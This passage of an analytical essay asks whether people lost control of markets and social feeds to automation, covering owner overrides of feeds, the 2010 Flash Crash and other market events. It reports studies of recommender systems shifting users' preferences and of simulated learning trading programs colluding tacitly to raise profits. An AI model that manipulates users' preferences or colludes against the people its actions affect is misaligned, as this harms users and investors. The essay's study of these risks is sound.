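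Russell and three colleagues, including Carroll and Dragan, used simulated users to study how to detect and prevent this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. According to CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, they found that some recommender systems would shift people's preferences, and proposed a way for companies to choose systems that stay closer to how those preferences would have developed anyway. This supports the mechanism, but simulated users cannot show how often it happens on real platforms. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for such effects as mixed and notes that almost every paper seems to use different definitions.

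If Russell is right, surveys are a weaker safeguard than Kleinberg's model suggests. A user whose tastes have changed may honestly report being satisfied with a feed they would once have disliked.

On Russell's reading, feeds are also a case of misalignment, which makes them a poor example of losing control without a misaligned machine. But whether a feed is misaligned depends on whose wishes count. A feed that maximised revenue for executives who wanted revenue was aligned with them, however badly it served its users. If the executives wanted people to have more valuable contact with friends, the feed failed them too, and an ordinary error in the objective is enough to explain the result.

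### When nobody can make the repair alone

A defender of the structural view can accept all these diagnoses and still object that a known repair is little use if no firm can adopt it alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. The obstacle is then the firms' situation, which the existence of a better design does not change.

Trading firms are clearly in such a situation. Aldridge describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by acting selfishly but both would gain from restraint. If both stay slow, both keep their profits. If only one invests in speed, it profits by trading against the other's outdated offers. If both invest, they pay for the equipment and competition removes the gains. In the example with five firms, a market maker that stayed slow would lose 8 cents at every price jump instead of at four out of five.

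Exchanges could change the rule, but they have a financial reason not to. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) found in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that the average trading fee on American exchanges is about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade. Exchanges earn far more by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. These sales came to between $675 million and $790 million in 2015, and the paper estimates $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022. If speed stopped mattering, traders would lose most of their reason to pay for these services.

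In the model, a single exchange that adopted batch auctions would attract traders and could charge them more, because it had solved a real problem for them. But other exchanges would copy it, and competition would push fees back down to nothing. The exchanges would also have lost their income from selling speed, so all of them would be worse off than before. Established exchanges that foresee this can all keep the old rule, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) still describes them as not adopting batch auctions.

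The design view can reasonably answer that collective rules are a normal part of design. The order book is a set of shared rules, and Aldridge describes the history of markets as a series of redesigns, each prompted by a technology that disrupted the previous design. According to Budish, Lee and Shim, a regulator would certainly solve the problem by requiring every exchange to use batch auctions. A smaller intervention might be enough, such as giving the first exchange to switch the exclusive right to use them for a limited period. Kulveit and colleagues, who defend the structural view, also call for comprehensive regulation and international coordination, so the two sides disagree less about the remedy than about whether anyone can make it last.

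The speed race is a structural problem for trading firms and exchanges, because no firm can end it alone and no exchange has much reason to try, but it is a design failure for a regulator with authority over all of them.

Feeds fit the design view more easily than trading algorithms in one respect, because a platform can change its ranking formula without waiting for its rivals, as Facebook did. If the harm comes from ranking by the wrong measure, the platform also has some reason to fix it, since users who get nothing from their visits may eventually leave. That reason disappears when the harm falls on people who do not use the platform, or when users stay despite regretting the time they spend. The fix then depends on someone outside the company.

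People with the authority to change a rule may not do so. Budish applies an argument by the economist Mancur Olson to the speed race: each investor loses too little to notice, while a few firms share billions of dollars a year and so have a strong incentive to keep the rule as it is.

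## The view that control moved to the owners, or that the public never had it

If a few trading firms and exchanges profit from the speed race and can keep its rules in place, control of the market may belong to those firms rather than having escaped people. Some writers make similar arguments about both platforms and trading infrastructure. Others doubt that the public ever had control to lose, because nobody steered prices or popular taste before computers either.

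### Power in the hands of owners

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that platforms treat people's behaviour as free raw material. They record it, use it to predict what people will do next, and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. She thinks these companies have a growing reason to steer their users, because the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. One of her examples is a message about voting that Facebook showed to about 60 million Americans on election day in 2010. Researchers estimated that it brought some 340,000 extra people to the polls. Zuboff argues that companies chose to do all this to make money, and that technology did not make it inevitable.

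She also asks who knows, who decides, and who decides who decides. She answers that the companies know, their form of market decides, and competition among them decides who decides. Only the first answer clearly puts the owners in charge. The last answer is close to Critch's idea of a process that continues regardless of who takes part, so her book also gives some support to the structural view.

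The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studies who gains from the physical and legal arrangements of trading, such as where an exchange puts its computers and who may connect to them. In *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), he shows that similar technology had different results in different markets. In American shares, new electronic venues welcomed fast traders, regulators encouraged venues to compete, and the old intermediaries lost their place. Large dealers in currencies and government bonds kept more of their position. Many currency dealers, for instance, had "last look", a brief chance to reject a trade at a price they had quoted. These differences suggest that faster computers and competition alone don't determine how a market develops.

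MacKenzie's comparison is good evidence that organised groups shape the rules of trading, but weaker evidence that they control prices. The six firms that won 82% of the speed races in London could count on making money from those races, but none could decide a share's price the following week. A platform's owner has more direct power, because one company runs the whole feed and can reorder posts at will.

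### Feeds changed on an owner's orders

A few days after the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook staff showed Mark Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. He agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigns to publishers. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that this made CNN, NPR and *The New York Times* more visible, and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Three people who knew about Zuckerberg's decision told them about it, and Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, confirmed that the company had made temporary changes.

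The new weighting was one of 63 "break glass" measures that Facebook had prepared for an emergency. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, describes twelve of them, using a leaked memo that he helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. Under one measure, Facebook cut a post's distribution in proportion to its software's estimate of how likely the post was to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely lost 60% of its distribution. Facebook also stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old. The exact effects and timing of most of the measures remain secret, which has contributed to a dispute over experiments that Facebook ran with academics during the election.

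Facebook withdrew many of its election measures in early December and restored several after rioters entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Fortune (2021) describes leaked documents that show managers approving extra restrictions at emergency meetings that day. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, replied that many measures had stayed in place throughout, and that responsibility for the attack lay with those who carried it out or incited it. The dispute is about whether Facebook acted in time, and nobody involved doubts that it could change its feed within days.

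Twitter made a faster and cruder change in February 2023. A tweet by Elon Musk about the Super Bowl had received about 9 million views, while one by President Biden had received nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports that Musk flew back to California on the Sunday night to demand answers, and that about 80 people worked on the problem. By Monday afternoon they had installed code that boosted his posts by a factor of 1,000 and let them bypass the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. By the next day the boost was smaller but still in place.

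Platformer based its report on interviews and internal documents. Musk called it "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee" (Fortune, 2023). A researcher at Queensland University of Technology collected Twitter data that appears to support Platformer's account (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*).

Twitter's engineers had several possible explanations for Musk's poor numbers. Many users had blocked or muted him, and by some internal estimates the system was showing his posts only about half as often as it should have. The multiplier worked whichever explanation was right, so an owner can control a particular outcome without understanding the system that produces it.

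TikTok staff routinely intervened in what users saw. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* summarises a January 2023 Forbes investigation, based on company sources and documents, into a "heating" button that staff used to push chosen videos into people's feeds until they reached a certain number of views. Staff did not have to wait for the ranking model to pick a video. One aim was to attract influencers and brands by inflating their audiences. Some employees also broke company rules by heating their own videos or those of their spouses.

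According to an internal TikTok document, heated videos accounted for 1 to 2% of all daily views, but TikTok told Forbes that videos promoted in the United States made up about 0.002% of the videos in users' feeds. Both figures could be right, because one counts views and the other counts videos. If they describe the same set of videos, a heated video received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. Evelyn Douek, a law professor quoted in Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), said that to some degree "the same old power structures are replicating" on social media, with the platform choosing winners and losers.

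### A new owner for TikTok's American feed

In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban, partly because legislators feared that China's government could manipulate the feed. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred part of the business to a mostly American-owned joint venture, TikTok USDS. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture and is its largest single shareholder, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026).

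The deal splits control of the feed among several companies. The joint venture sets moderation policy and reviews the code. It also promises, in an announcement published by the investor Silver Lake, to retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud. But ByteDance still owns the intellectual property behind the algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. TikTok's existing American companies keep the advertising and online shopping, and Fortune (2026) expects the venture to keep producing meaningful revenue for ByteDance.

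The Trump administration maintains that the venture now controls the algorithm and that the deal resolves the security concerns. Senator Edward Markey (2026) disagrees. In a May letter to the venture's president, he complained that the licence preserves the relationship Congress meant to end, and that after four months the venture had disclosed almost nothing about how it would retrain the algorithm. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, which by Oracle's estimate would take three years to review. Even then, reviewers might not be able to tell subtle manipulation from ordinary commercial ranking. Markey also describes a scenario in which ByteDance hides a malicious change in an urgent security update, forcing the venture to choose between protecting its users immediately and checking the code properly.

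New America's *Trump’s TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* treats the sale as a sign of how power over public debate is being reorganised. That reading has some force, since the government decided who could own the feed and approved the buyers. The sale also shows that a legislature can intervene in such a system when it wants to. However, the safeguards announced so far cover data, code and moderation, and do not specify what the feed should maximise. The new owners could retrain every model and still aim to bring people back as often as possible.

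### Changing a result without giving up the objective

Defenders of the structural view can accept that all these overrides happened. Musk changed whose posts came first and TikTok's staff changed which videos spread, but both companies kept ranking almost everything else by engagement. An owner may be able to change any single output yet be unable to stop ranking by engagement without losing users and revenue to rivals.

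Their best evidence comes from experiments at Facebook in 2020. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. Staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way and moved those posts down the feed. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in the feed, but visits no longer fell, and Facebook approved this weaker version. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never makes such a change solely because of its effect on time spent.

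The stronger version reduced visits, but Facebook may still have been able to accept that loss. The experiments compared two versions of Facebook, and the reported results do not show whether the lost visits went to a competitor. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of shareholder votes, so other investors could not have removed him for accepting the loss.

Competition may not have been the only reason for caution. Sources told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed a tool that would have notified people who had interacted with false news, because most notifications would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this and said the tool was less effective than the company had hoped. If the sources are right, Facebook was also protecting itself from politicians.

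Facebook has also given up some engagement-based ranking for long periods. From late 2019, for content about politics and social issues, it phased out models that promoted posts people were likely to reshare. Rosen wrote two years later that this change was still in place. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports another lasting shift. By contrast, the higher weight on news quality lasted only weeks. Employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Facebook reversed the change in December 2020, the Deccan Herald reported. Before the 2022 midterm elections, the former head of Facebook's civic integrity team, quoted in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, noted that the company's published plans did not mention temporary ranking changes.

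Gregor Wiedemann, writing for Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer has to order a right-wing slant on X, because the ranking model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform and that populists are good at provoking it. If he is right, the owner's wishes and the engagement objective produce the same feed, so nobody can tell from the feed which one is responsible. The feeds would differ only when an owner wants something that reduces engagement.

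### Prices that nobody set

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason for doubting that anyone ever steered a market. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular place, trade or customer. No planner could collect it all in time to use it, but prices make this unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

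Hayek thought the market's main strength was that no one controlled it. If he was right, humanity as a whole had no control of prices to lose to trading programs. But individuals did control smaller outcomes. A manufacturer could reliably buy tin, and an investor could reliably sell a share at close to its current value. In normal conditions, automation has helped people do these things by making trading cheaper.

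Markets also failed badly before high-frequency trading existed. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day fall. A presidential commission blamed much of the selling on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund sells shares, or futures contracts based on them, as prices fall.

In a simple version, the manager of a $100 million fund wants its value never to fall below $80 million. The manager keeps three times the difference, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million, the difference shrinks to $14 million, and the rule now allows only $42 million in shares. The fund still has $54 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million. If many funds follow the same rule, their sales push prices down further, and each has to sell again.

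The 1987 crash therefore doesn't fully support either side. It shows that a market can spiral downward without programs that react in millionths of a second. But portfolio insurers were following a formula, often with a computer's help, so the crash was already partly mechanical. People without any formula can also panic together. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash and found that they had reacted more to the fall in prices than to any news item. The crash of 1929, when the Dow fell by more than 10% on each of two consecutive days, is a clearer example of a market failing under human decisions.

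The structural reply is that a decentralised process made of human decisions differs from one made of machine decisions. Hayek's manufacturer knows about tin, whereas the Dutch firms' trading models left out the businesses behind the shares. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because fund managers who study companies still trade and their orders still move prices. Evidence from Nasdaq also suggests that fast programs help prices adjust to new information.

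Speed is a more important difference. The 1987 crash took a whole trading day, which gave officials time to telephone each other, and before trading opened the next morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply banks with money. In a crash that lasts minutes, officials have to rely on what they decided in advance. A human trader can also stop to consider whether a price makes sense, while a program stops only if someone has built in a check. But stopping does not always help others, since the brokers who ignored their phones in 1987 left their clients unable to sell.

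### Who chose the news before

Before social media, the people who controlled culture were easier to identify than those who controlled the market, and they did not include ordinary readers. In 1950 the journalism researcher David Manning White published a study of an American newspaper editor he called Mr Gates. For a week, Mr Gates wrote down why he rejected each news agency story. He rejected about nine-tenths of the material, often for personal reasons such as disliking the subject. In 1968 the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson had appointed after riots in American cities, criticised the press for seeing the country from a white perspective. Many people who can now publish to a large audience had no way to do so then.

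This history makes it implausible that "the public" once controlled culture and then lost that control to ranked feeds. Some people and institutions did control particular outcomes. Editors decided what went on the front page, and from 1949 to 1987 American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. Like a press baron, a platform's owner can promote a favoured story, but the owner reaches far more people and can show each of them something different.

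That last difference gives the structural view its best reply. Newspaper readers may have had little influence over editors, but they all saw the same front page and could compare it with a rival's. They also knew which editor was responsible, and could complain and ask for a reason. Mr Gates could give his reasons, even if some were poor. Users of a personalised feed cannot see what others are shown, and the company's engineers may be unable to explain why a model chose a particular post.

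### Evidence that would separate the views

TikTok's change of owner is an unusual chance to compare how much the owners and the algorithm's objective each influence the feed. Researchers could track what American users see as the venture retrains the algorithm, and compare it with feeds in other countries. Large changes that follow the new owners' stated priorities would favour the concentration view, especially if the changes reduced viewing and the owners kept them anyway. If the feed kept promoting the same kinds of video, that would give some support to the structural view, although the new owners might want the same thing as the old ones.

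A costly change that a platform kept for years would be stronger evidence. If its users stayed and its business survived, ranking for engagement was the owners' choice all along. If users moved to rivals and one platform after another had to reverse course, owners would have much less freedom than their overrides suggest. Facebook's experiments cannot settle this, because the company weakened the change before anyone could see how competitors or users would respond over time.

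Testing the claim that nobody ever had control requires evidence from before automation. For markets, one could compare how often prices collapsed without news, how long investigators took to explain each collapse, and whether officials could stop it. For the press, one could check whether complaints, cancelled subscriptions or broadcasting rules changed what people read and watched. If earlier supervisors and readers did no better than their successors, no control was lost. If they did better, one would also need to check when the decline began, because a decline that began before automation would need another cause.

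Comparing markets with similar rules but different degrees of automation is the most useful way to separate the effect of machine decisions from that of decentralisation. MacKenzie's contrast between shares and bonds comes close, but those markets also differ in their rules and in who may trade. A staggered change like the New York Stock Exchange's in 2003 is a better test, if researchers measure sudden price collapses as well as the cost of trading.

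## Can people still explain what automated markets do?

If automation has made markets harder to understand, this should be clearest when officials investigate a price collapse that has no obvious cause. The most closely studied case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index was already down more than 300 points that day when it fell another 600 in five minutes. Most shares had recovered by three o'clock.

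### The crash of 6 May 2010

The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth roughly $55,000. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the CFTC, the futures regulator.

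At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the asset manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' description of the program, which aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600. It therefore sold faster whenever other traders traded more, even if they did so only because prices were falling.

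High-frequency traders and long-term investors bought some of these contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

High-frequency traders then began passing contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more. The selling program sold more when volume was high, though hardly any of this volume came from fast traders willing to keep what they bought.

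By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Some individual shares kept falling. Many small investors had left orders to sell automatically if a price dropped below a certain level, and these orders reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes. By 3:08 most prices were close to their pre-crash levels.

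### Three accounts of the cause

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published preliminary findings within twelve days of the crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). They could not yet explain the crash, but they had a list of possible causes. It included a wave of futures selling, delays in market data and a sudden withdrawal by market makers, as the industry association FIA reported from a meeting that month. The final report is dated 30 September, almost five months after the crash, on the page for the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). It concluded that one very large, badly timed automated sale had hit a market that was already fragile.

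Kirilenko and his co-authors asked whether fast traders had behaved unusually. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and held, and classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. For each second, they compared changes in these traders' holdings with recent price changes, both over the three days before the crash and while prices fell. They found no significant overall change in this relationship for the high-frequency traders, but it did change for slower market makers.

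The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fast programs apparently traded as they did every day, buying a little and selling it again quickly, which was far too little to absorb the selling. This is the best evidence for a structural reading of the crash, since it suggests that the fast programs worked as intended while the market failed. It is not conclusive, because the fall lasted less than 14 minutes and the data leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they would not show a fast trader cancelling its offers to buy.

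The journal received this paper in December 2010 and did not accept it until June 2016, but the regulators had used an early version in their own report. The two accounts therefore agree partly because they rely on the same evidence.

Prosecutors gave a different explanation in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. They accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in Britain, of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. CFTC (2015) announced parallel civil charges. Miedema and Lynch reported in *U.K. speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'* that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash.

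LaBerta (2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement in *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, describes the method. From 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, Sarao's software kept five, and later six, sell orders of 600 contracts each slightly above the best price, and replaced or modified them more than 19,000 times so that nobody could accept them. They made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the book. Anyone who took them to be genuine would have thought many more people wanted to sell than actually did. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

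Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

His plea does not show that he caused the crash. He cancelled his main set of orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, but placed other false orders until 2:45. According to LaBerta, he had also used the technique for more than four hours the day before, when there was no crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found little or no relationship between large orders placed away from the best price and later price changes. They think it highly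 unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

Outside researchers cannot rule out that Sarao contributed to the crash, though, because they have never seen the code of the programs that traded that day, and some of those programs may have reacted to orders like his. The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were arriving up to 90 seconds late. Shortly after the five-second pause, the system started marking them as delayed, and prices began to recover just after that, so either the pause or the marking might have brought buyers back.

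The regulators' account is still the most convincing of the three. Sarao may have made a fragile market worse, but that is a much smaller role than O'Reilly gave him. The selling program, which Daly calls unsophisticated in *The Telltale Trade*, was also poorly designed, since a price limit would have stopped it from selling into a collapse. Blaming the market's structure therefore requires evidence that another large sale could have had the same effect. A simulation by Aldrich and his co-authors offers some theoretical support for this. In it, the risk of a crash depended on the number of fast traders taking other people's offers relative to the number of slower investors.

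### Treasury bonds and the pound

On 15 October 2014, something similar happened in the market for US government bonds. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Yields had moved more in a single day only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement. The only notable news this time was a slightly disappointing retail sales report, released more than an hour earlier.

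Staff from five agencies published their findings nine months later in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). They found no single cause. Firms that trade with their own money, often at high speed, had reduced the size of their offers but kept their spreads narrow. Banks had widened their spreads, and for a time posted few or no offers to sell. Just before the swing, a surge of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers. During the swing, an unusual number of trades had the same firm on both sides. The staff could not say whether the cancellations or these "self-trades" helped cause the swing. They also asked whether making markets work better on an average day might also expose them to rare but severe disruptions.

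The pound fell about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and most of the fall took less than 40 seconds. Early commentators blamed a *Financial Times* article about Brexit. The Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) used trading records to show that the pound had started falling before the article appeared.

The inquiry took three months and found a combination of causes. Few people trade the pound at that hour, and some of the staff on duty had less experience with the currency and knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions. Banks that had sold currency options also had to sell pounds as the price fell, much as portfolio insurers had to sell shares in 1987. The inquiry estimated that this hedging and customers' automatic orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, while the two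 trading platforms it studied handled just over £2 billion in ten minutes.

The inquiry could not identify what started the selling. Each of those platforms normally handles only about 5 to 10% of trading in the pound, and their records did not include the traders' names. Bank for International Settlements staff therefore could not rule out a typing error or deliberate manipulation. Better records might have settled the question, so the inquiry's failure to find a cause is weak evidence that the market itself had become too complex to understand.

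### Knight Capital

Investigators had much less trouble explaining what happened at the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had updated the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one server. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the old code on that server was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the feature that told it when to stop and had not retested the old code.

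While processing 212 small orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the SEC, more than the $440 million it first announced. SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and fined it $12 million.

This was a plain failure, because the program did not do what Knight wanted and correctly updating one server would have prevented the loss. The case therefore does not support the idea of control lost through success, despite the speed of the damage. The failure was easy to explain because a single firm owned the faulty program and the records of what it did. In a flash crash, the relevant programs belong to many competing firms.

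### Spikes too fast for people to react

Much smaller crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for sudden jumps and falls. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% in total (more than 16 cents on a $20 share), all within 1.5 seconds. They counted rises in the same way and found 18,520 jumps and falls, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

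They also found that the pattern of these events changed for those lasting less than about a second. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that a king is in checkmate, so they argued that people could not take part in the fastest events. They interpreted the change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines interact.

The counts show that prices often move faster than anyone can respond, but not that programs caused these moves by reacting to each other, because the data did not identify the traders. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied similar events in four volatile months and traced most of them to a type of order that can take offers at several exchanges at once. One large order of this kind can use up the offers at ten successive prices in a fraction of a second, even if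 a person decided to send it.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used data that identified fast traders. It found that they usually traded against extreme moves in a single share, by buying when others were selling heavily. When several shares moved sharply at once, however, fast traders overall worsened the imbalance between buying and selling. Most isolated spikes therefore probably have ordinary explanations, but the rarer events that affect many shares are more worrying.

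### Programs that learn not to compete

In all these cases, investigators could at least assume that people had written the programs' trading rules. But programs that learn their own rules might find a profitable strategy that their owners never considered. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that learning programs in a simulated market earned profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or instruction to cooperate.

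In each round of the simulation, a few programs are given an asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell. Other traders buy and sell at random, some investors respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. The programs cannot see each other's orders.

A simplified example shows why trading programs might gain from restraint. Suppose an asset trading at $10.00 is really worth $11.20, two programs have correctly calculated this, and every share they buy raises the price by a cent. The table shows the profit in one round, with both programs paying the final price.

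| Shares bought by A and B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 (competition) | $10.80 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 30 and 30 (restraint) | $10.60 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 45 and 30 (A takes advantage) | $10.75 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Both programs do better if they hold back, but each can gain in the short run by buying more. Holding back also makes the price less accurate by keeping it further below the true value of $11.20.

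Dou and his co-authors found two ways in which programs came to hold back. In the first, which can work when there is little random trading, a program learns to treat an unexpected price move as a sign that its rival has traded too much, and responds by trading aggressively for a while. The programs learn to punish each other this way without ever agreeing to do so. In the example, A gains $2.25 by taking advantage of B once. If B responds with two rounds of full competition, A loses $2 in each round and ends up worse off.

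The other mechanism operates when random trading is heavy, and it comes from a flaw in how the programs learn. They use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation and updates it after every round:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is how quickly the program learns and ρ is the weight it gives to future profit. Suppose ρ is 0, α is 0.1, and a program estimates that buying 45 shares earns $20 and buying 30 earns $18. Random trading then causes it to lose $30 on the larger order. Its estimate for that order drops to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = $15, so it switches to the smaller one. Because it experiments less over time, it may never retry the larger order enough to correct the estimate. An overestimate caused by good luck doesn't last, because the program keeps placing the larger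 order and soon corrects the estimate. Large orders have more variable results, so the programs tend to stop placing them. If they all learn this way, they all trade too little and earn more as a result.

To distinguish the two mechanisms, the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. Other programs that had learned to punish responded aggressively before returning to restraint, while those whose restraint came from biased learning did not retaliate. In both cases, other investors faced a less liquid market and less accurate prices.

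If this happened in a real market, it would be the strongest example so far of a structural transfer. Each program would make money for its owner without malfunctioning or breaking an instruction, while investors got worse prices. But the simulation does not show that this happens in real markets. Its programs had a very long time to learn in a market whose basic conditions stayed the same, whereas real firms keep changing their programs and new competitors can enter. The Dutch regulator found no reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, at the trading firms it studied in 2022. In 2026 it described models that keep learning, which makes the risk more relevant, but a model that keeps updating its price forecasts is not necessarily learning how to respond to rivals.

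### What better records can explain

Investigators now have much better data than in 2010, when American regulators had to piece together records from many separate markets. In 2012 the SEC ordered the national securities exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks each order in American shares and options from when a trader places it until it is filled or cancelled. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. They have also had to report their trades in US government bonds since 2017.

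Officials have also become better at recognising manipulation, partly because Sarao taught investigators how to spot spoofing. The investigators used what they learned to reprogram their detection software. More than a dozen people have since faced spoofing charges, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

The audit trail still has gaps. It does not cover futures, where the 2010 crash began, so investigators have to combine it with the CFTC's records. Brokers' clocks may also be off by up to 50 milliseconds, while the speed races that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London lasted only millionths of a second, so investigators cannot always tell from brokers' records alone who acted first.

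How well people can explain a market disturbance depends on who holds the data. On 7 April 2025, American share prices jumped and fell back within minutes after a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Journalists quickly traced the report's spread through social media and television, but public data could not show how much of the buying came from programs that read headlines.

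On 10 October, after Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of customers' bets made with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass. On the exchange Binance, a token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, but it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance had been valuing customers' collateral using prices from its own order book. It changed this method and compensated customers. This part of the crash was therefore a design failure with a known fix.

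Supervisors probably did not understand crashes better before high-frequency trading. The presidential commission on the 1987 crash reported in under three months, compared with about five months for the Flash Crash, nine for the Treasury swing and three for the fall in the pound. But economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash, as they do about Sarao's role in the Flash Crash. This history does not show that understanding steadily declined as automation spread. Investigators can now reconstruct events in far greater detail, but they often still cannot say what would have happened if one trader had acted differently.

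Learning programs could make automated markets harder to explain. An order record can show that two programs traded cautiously, but not why. They might have learned to punish competition, become cautious because of bad luck, or had strict risk limits. Dou and his co-authors could tell their two mechanisms apart because they could experiment on the programs. A supervisor would need similar access to the programs that firms use.

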